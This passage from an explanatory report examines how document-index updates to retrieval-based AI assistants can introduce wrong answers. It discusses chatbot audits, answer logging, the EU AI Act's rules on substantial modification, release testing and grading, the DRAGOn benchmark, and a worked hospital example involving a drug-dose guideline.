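Full Fact has since started an audit in which it asks chatbots the same questions every day. Its first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, covers ten weeks, with answers to 22 questions checked by hand. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or failed to account for a policy change. Daily repetition improves on a single test because it can show when an answer changed. It can't by itself show whether a new document, a new model or ordinary variation caused the change, since the companies control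 all three.

### Why errors after an update are hard to count

These cases and audits make it fairly clear that retrieval errors reach the public. They don't show what share of answers an update makes worse, and user complaints would be a poor way to measure this.

People rarely report errors they don't notice. In early tests of GOV.UK Chat, some users believed its answers could not be wrong because the information came from the government's website, and others thought they would spot any mistake, according to GDS (2024). GDS responded by explaining the risks when people first open the assistant. That should help, but users still can't tell from a warning which answers are wrong.

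Complaints also over-represent errors that soon become obvious. Someone who is told an old registration fee discovers the mistake when they pay. A patient who takes too much of a drug because of a wrong answer might become ill without anybody suspecting the assistant, especially if they were already ill. Ten complaints could mean a hundred errors if users report one in ten, or ten thousand if they report one in a thousand. An operator cannot tell which without reviewing a random sample of answers.

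AI companies may not know their error rates either. The BBC has suggested as much, as The Decoder, a technology news site, reports.

### Logging the index version

Even an operator that finds every wrong answer can't tell how many came from an update unless it can reconstruct what the model received at the time. Suppose a hospital learns in June that its assistant gave a wrong dose in April. If staff ask the same question again, they test the June index. The page responsible may be gone and the answer may now be correct, so they need a record of what the model received in April.

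| What to record with each answer | What it allows an investigator to do |
|---|---|
| Index version and time | List the updates that came before the error |
| Retrieved passages, with their versions and order | See whether the error was already in the prompt |
| A few passages ranked just below the cut | Detect displacement, as with the kidney page |
| Model, instructions and search settings | Check whether something else changed on the same day |
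| Question and full answer, including earlier turns | Ask the same question again under the same conditions |

The operator also has to keep the old snapshots, or enough to rebuild them, because a version number is useless without the index it refers to.

With these records, the hospital can test what caused the wrong answer. Suppose it changed both the index and the model in April. Staff can ask the question several times with each of the four combinations of old and new index and model. If the wrong answer appears only with the new index, under either model, the index update caused it. If it appears only with the new model, under either index, the model change caused it. If it appears only when both are new, the two changes caused it together, and the hospital could fix the problem by reversing either one. The index swap by Lewis, Perez and colleagues was the simplest form of this test.

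Storage is unlikely to be the obstacle. Ten passages of 600 tokens take up roughly 24 kilobytes in English, so the passages for 50,000 questions a month would take up about 1.2 gigabytes, a trivial amount for a hospital. Copies of the index take more space, but an operator can avoid most of that by storing only what changed between versions.

Privacy is a better reason to hesitate about keeping logs. A question to a medical assistant can reveal an illness, and a longer log exposes more people if it leaks. The operator can limit this risk by storing the retrieved passages separately from anything that identifies the user, and by deleting routine entries after a fixed period. But it should keep the entry for any disputed answer. The tribunal decided Moffatt's claim 15 months after the conversation with the chatbot, so a 12-month limit would have deleted the entry before the decision.

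## Rules and procedures for releasing an update

Good logs let an operator trace a wrong answer to an update, but only after somebody has received the answer. A release procedure is meant to catch the fault earlier. EU law requires a new review after some changes to some AI systems, but it does not settle whether changing an assistant's documents counts as such a change.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

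The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it serves a listed sensitive purpose, such as recruitment or education, or if it is part of a regulated product that an outside body must assess. The hospital's medicines assistant would be high-risk if it counted as a medical device that an outside body must assess, while an assistant that answers questions about staff parking would not be.

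The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, must first show through a conformity assessment that the system meets the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", according to *Article 43* in the European Commission's online copy of the Act. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a think tank on regulation, explains that a modification is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and if it either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, an explanatory note to the Act, gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples.

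None of these provisions mentions retrieval, so applying them to a document index requires interpretation. CERRE lists the "integration of additional data sources" among the changes that may affect compliance. Connecting the hospital's assistant to patients' records would fit that description. Adding one more guideline to a collection of hundreds seems closer to an example that CERRE leaves open, in which a company regularly retrains its recruitment software on the latest twelve months of applications.

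sysart, a consultancy, takes a broad view and tells companies to evaluate every adjustment to retrieval against the definition. This is a reasonable precaution, and much less work than it may sound, because an evaluation that ends with "this is routine" does not lead to a new conformity assessment.

A provider can also plan for routine updates in the first assessment. The assessment could state that the pharmacy will add and replace guidance every week, describe the tests that each batch must pass, and limit what a batch may contain. An update within those limits would then be a planned change. The Act has a separate exception for planned changes to systems that "continue to learn", but it is doubtful whether that covers an index that staff update by hand.

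Anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider, so a hospital that buys an assistant and then connects it to new kinds of documents could take on the seller's duties.

CERRE gives an example of a routine update that could make another system work less well. A hospital uses four AI systems from different companies. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to determine when to raise an alarm on the ward. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients. Its provider declared such updates in advance, so this one probably isn't a substantial modification. But the alarm system was designed around the old estimates, so it may now work less well even though it hasn't changed. Documents in an index can affect each other in the same way, as when the new tarvexin guideline displaced the kidney page.

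The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a high-risk system to have an appropriate level of accuracy and perform consistently throughout its life, and requires its instructions to include its level of accuracy. That figure describes the system at one point in time, so the instructions would become wrong if later guidelines made the system less accurate. However, Article 15 sets no interval for measuring accuracy again.

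The same article requires protection against tampering. It lists attacks on a model's training data, but not attacks on the documents a model retrieves. A planted document would presumably fall under the article's more general requirement that systems resist unauthorised attempts to alter their outputs.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service revised in October 2026, gives a starting date of 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that a system already on the market by then falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, though public authorities have a separate rule. A weekly batch of guidelines does not seem to be a design change, so an assistant that a private hospital launches before August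 2028 might stay outside these rules for years.

Official guidance may make this clearer, but in June 2026 the Commission was still working on its guidelines about substantial modification. By October, only one of the planned technical standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management. The Commission's online copy of Article 43 predates the 2026 amendments, so a provider should check the current wording. For now, operators mostly have to decide for themselves how to review an update.

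### Testing first or monitoring afterwards

One approach is to treat every index update as a release that has to pass a test. Ning and Li come close to this by recommending that every release affecting retrieval be reported with its excess answer churn, the change in answers beyond ordinary variation. But they say churn alone does not justify blocking a release.

The best argument for testing an update before release is that monitoring can catch an error only after users have received it. Restoring the old index doesn't help a patient who has already taken too much of a drug. A test also compares the two snapshots under the same conditions, whereas in live use the questions differ from week to week and the model may change.

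The alternative is to release updates as they come and watch the results. A news archive can change every few minutes, and no team could approve each change by hand. If nearly every update passes, approval is also likely to become a formality. Live questions include odd wordings and subjects that nobody thought to test. Most importantly, delaying an update can also do harm. If a recommended dose is reduced, the assistant keeps giving the old one until the update is approved.

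A rough calculation shows when each side is right. Suppose an update would correct a wrong answers per day, and the review takes d days. Waiting for the review then costs a × d wrong answers. Suppose also that the update has a probability f of containing a fault, which would add b wrong answers per day until monitoring found it after m days. If the test catches such a fault with probability c, testing prevents on average

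f × c × b × m

wrong answers. Testing first is worthwhile if this is larger than a × d.

For example, suppose the update would correct two wrong answers per day but has a 10% chance of containing a fault that adds five per day for 60 days. If testing would catch 60% of such faults, it prevents an average of 0.1 × 0.6 × 5 × 60 = 18 wrong answers. Delaying the update for a five-day review leaves 10 wrong answers uncorrected, so the review is worthwhile. A ten-day review leaves 20, so it isn't. A test that runs overnight leaves about 2.

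These numbers are invented, and the calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. But it suggests that the two sides disagree mainly about slow human reviews. Neither side has much reason to object to an automated comparison that finishes by morning, unless the documents change faster than it can run.

Some of the harm from delay is also avoidable. If an old dose is dangerous, the hospital can immediately withdraw the page that lists it and take longer to prepare the replacement. The assistant should then decline to answer, although it might still answer from what it learned in training.

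### Grading updates by risk

Most operators will probably want a compromise between these positions, with quick checks on every update and slow checks on those that could do the most harm. The table shows how the hospital might arrange this.

| Update | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| New telephone number or parking rule | Automated comparison of search results | Routine monitoring |
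| Ordinary batch of ward guidance | The same, plus grounding checks and a quick look at changed answers | Regular review of a random sample |
| Doses or allergies, or the first documents on a subject | A specialist reads every changed document and every changed answer | A few users first |
| New embedding model, passage boundaries or ranking | The full set of test questions, as for a new model | A few users first |
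| Urgent withdrawal of dangerous advice | A quick check that the page has gone | The normal review, on the same day |

European regulators already sort software changes in a simpler way. CERRE describes medical device guidance that uses a flowchart and examples to separate significant changes from minor ones. Draft cybersecurity guidance sorts updates by whether they create or increase a risk that the original assessment did not anticipate. CERRE suggests similar lists of examples for the AI Act.

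The weakness of grading is that someone has to choose the grade before anyone knows what the update does. The size of an update is a poor guide, since a single page removed the kidney warning. Its subject is only a slightly better guide, because a page about ward routines for pneumonia might look harmless and still push a dosing exception out of the results.

The grade should therefore depend partly on the search comparison, which is easy enough to run on every update. The pharmacy could keep a list of passages whose loss must be noticed, such as exceptions for kidney disease, pregnancy and allergies. If one of them dropped out of the results for any saved question, the software would move the update to a higher grade, whatever grade the uploader had given it.

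No published study appears to have measured whether grading updates in this way reduces errors. The grading could easily fail if staff learn to label their updates as routine to avoid review.

### Keeping the test questions current

All of these tests rely on saved questions with expected answers, which go out of date when the documents change. If the pharmacy halves the tarvexin dose to 250 mg, a test that still expects 500 mg will fail the correct answer and pass the outdated one, so the hospital might reject a correct update. Nobody has written questions about new content yet, so mistakes there cannot lower the score.

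If revisions change the correct answers to 2% of the test questions each month and no one updates the expected answers, about 22% of them will be wrong after a year (1 − 0.98^12), and a system that answers every question correctly will score about 78%.

Keeping the test useful takes four kinds of work:

- Retire or correct questions whose source has changed. Each question needs a record of the passages behind its expected answer, so that software can flag it when one of them changes. Correcting the answer is often better than deleting the question, because a question about a fact that has just changed is a good way to find leftover copies of the old version.
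- Write new questions from the differences between the old and new documents. If a guideline gains a five-day limit, somebody should add a question about the length of the course.
- Keep a stable core of questions whose answers seldom change. These make scores comparable over time and can reveal damage to pages that nobody edited. The core should include the ordinary question about the tarvexin dose, with the kidney exception as a required part of the answer. A question that mentioned kidney disease would be less useful here, since it would probably bring the kidney page straight back to the top of the results.
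- Include questions that should get no answer. When the hospital deletes a document, the questions that only it could answer belong in this group. When the hospital adds one, some questions may have to leave the group.

When a correct answer changes, both snapshots should be marked against the new answer. The old snapshot will fail the question, which is fair because that failure is the reason for the update.

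### DRAGOn: test questions from the news

Software can do much of the tedious work of writing new questions every week. Chernogorskii, Averkiev and colleagues (2025) built *DRAGOn*, a test for retrieval systems that draws its questions from a changing collection of Russian news.

Their software collects articles from popular news sites every day, compares the collection with the previous version and passes on only the new material. If a site has edited an article several times, the software keeps the latest version. A language model then extracts three-part facts, such as (Morty Smith, voice, Keisuke Chiba). The software discards any fact that is already in Wikidata, a public database, and treats the rest as new. From the Morty Smith fact, the model writes the question "Who voiced Morty Smith?", with Keisuke Chiba as the expected answer. Other questions combine two facts or ask for a list.

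Several filters then remove ungrammatical questions, questions that do not match the facts behind them, and questions that two small models can answer without any documents. Another model rates the remaining questions on eight criteria, including whether the answer is correct and whether it is the only one. The final test has 150 questions of each of four types. Every version of the test has a number, and every published score is tied to a version, so readers don't mistake an easier set of questions for a better system.

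Chernogorskii and colleagues had three experts check each question in sample sets from April, May and June. The experts judged the expected answer correct for 92% to 96% of the questions, but unique for only 76% to 80%. More than one musician may fit one of the paper's own example questions, about who performed at a venue called M-bar and met the television presenter Dmitry Dibrov.

These flaws matter less in a ranking, because every system answers the same questions. But a hospital needs to know whether particular answers are right, and expected answers that are wrong 4% to 8% of the time are too unreliable for drug doses. Software could draft the hospital's questions, but a pharmacist should approve them.

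The test seems to detect changes in the search. With one model writing the answers, the average score from an automated judge rose from 0.72 to 0.82 when a different embedding model found the passages.

*DRAGOn* covers only part of what a release test needs. It has no questions that should go unanswered, and Chernogorskii and colleagues did not compare the same system before and after an update. Its questions come from new facts, so the method would produce one about the five-day course but none about the kidney page, whose text stayed the same. A hospital would still need a stable core to test that page. It would also have to find new facts by comparing its own documents with their previous version, since Wikidata contains few of a hospital's rules.

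### Releasing the tarvexin guideline

Suppose the hospital had used a release procedure for the guideline that displaced its kidney page. The steps below resemble a workflow that Ning and Li recommend but did not test. Researchers have tested some of the steps separately, but apparently not the whole sequence.

The pharmacy first records the guideline's author and approver, the date it takes effect, the documents it replaces and the answers it should change. The last item is easy to forget but useful, because if the pharmacy expects only the length of the treatment course to change, any other difference is a warning. This step is recommended practice but is not backed by a study.

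A second pharmacist then screens the guideline for errors and decides which documents are now in force. The new guideline gives the same pneumonia dose as the old dosing page, so the old page may now be redundant. Withdrawing the old page would have prevented the original error, but only by luck. The kidney page would have moved back up to third place, but the next document about tarvexin could have pushed it out again. In this example, the screener leaves the old page in place.

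Some evidence supports deciding which version is current when an update is released, rather than leaving the choice to the model. In *Ingest-Time Fact Compilation for Cost-Efficient and Reliable Question Answering over Revised Corpora*, Wild, Takahashi and Uraki (2026) gave an inexpensive model 64 invented records, which mixed current values with drafts, old revisions and withdrawn entries, along with rules for choosing between them. The model gave the right value, source and revision in 1 of 30 trials. When it received a single record with the choice already made, it was right in all 30. A stronger model was right in 11 of 15 trials with the mixed records.

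Because the single record already contained the answer, the result shows that a cheap model can read a record, but it is little evidence about whether software could choose the right one from a hospital's real files. Wild and colleagues also had a model rewrite real text as separate facts, and an automated judge found that 2.4% of the facts from press-conference transcripts lacked support in the source. An error at this stage would affect every later answer that used the fact, so someone should check a sample of the stored facts.

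Next, software builds the new index separately while users continue to search the old one. This ordinary engineering practice keeps users from searching a half-finished index. The software can also search for each new passage using the passage's own text. If the search doesn't return the passage, it probably wasn't indexed correctly.

The team then puts the same saved questions to both indexes. If the retrieved passages differ for 30 of 2,000 questions, the model answers those 30 twice with each snapshot, which makes 120 answers. This is the best-tested step, since Ning and Li built their experiment on it. They add that the team should choose the questions before seeing any results, and vary the order in which it tests the snapshots in case the model service changes during the test. The team should also keep every answer, including failures, because replacing only the disappointing ones would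 distort the measure of ordinary variation.

The new tarvexin answer then passes an automated grounding check because the retrieved passages support every claim in it. Researchers have measured how often such checks are wrong, though mostly on public data.

A pharmacist now reads the changed answers beside the old ones, along with a selection of unchanged answers about high-risk drugs. The kidney exception is in the old answer but missing from the new one. The kidney page is also on the list of passages that dropped out of the results, so the pharmacist has a second chance to notice the omission. The pharmacy adds the exception to the guideline, in the same passage as the dose, and the team repeats the comparison. Studies have found that reviewers miss many errors in ordinary answers, but nobody seems to have measured how many they catch when comparing answers from two snapshots.

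The corrected update then goes to a few users. If the assistant answers 50,000 questions a month and 5% of them use the new index for three days, it will answer about 250 questions from that index. A fault that affects one answer in a thousand has only a 22% chance of appearing among them, so a small release is a poor way to find rare errors. It mainly limits the damage, since a full release would have produced about five of these wrong answers in the same three days. It can also reveal obvious problems, such as slow searches or a jump in abstentions. The hospital should probably choose one ward rather than random users, so that two doctors treating the same patient don't get different advice.

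For a high-risk system, this step may also raise a legal question. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not "testing in real-world conditions", which has separate rules. CERRE says it is unclear how these provisions apply when companies try out updated versions on some of their users.

Finally, the hospital keeps the old index so that it can switch back, which is also recommended practice. However, restoring last month's index restores last month's advice, including any page the hospital has since withdrawn as dangerous, so urgent deletions should apply to the stored copy as well as the live one. If only one document is at fault, removing it is often safer than reversing the whole update, but this also changes the index, so the team should run the comparison again.
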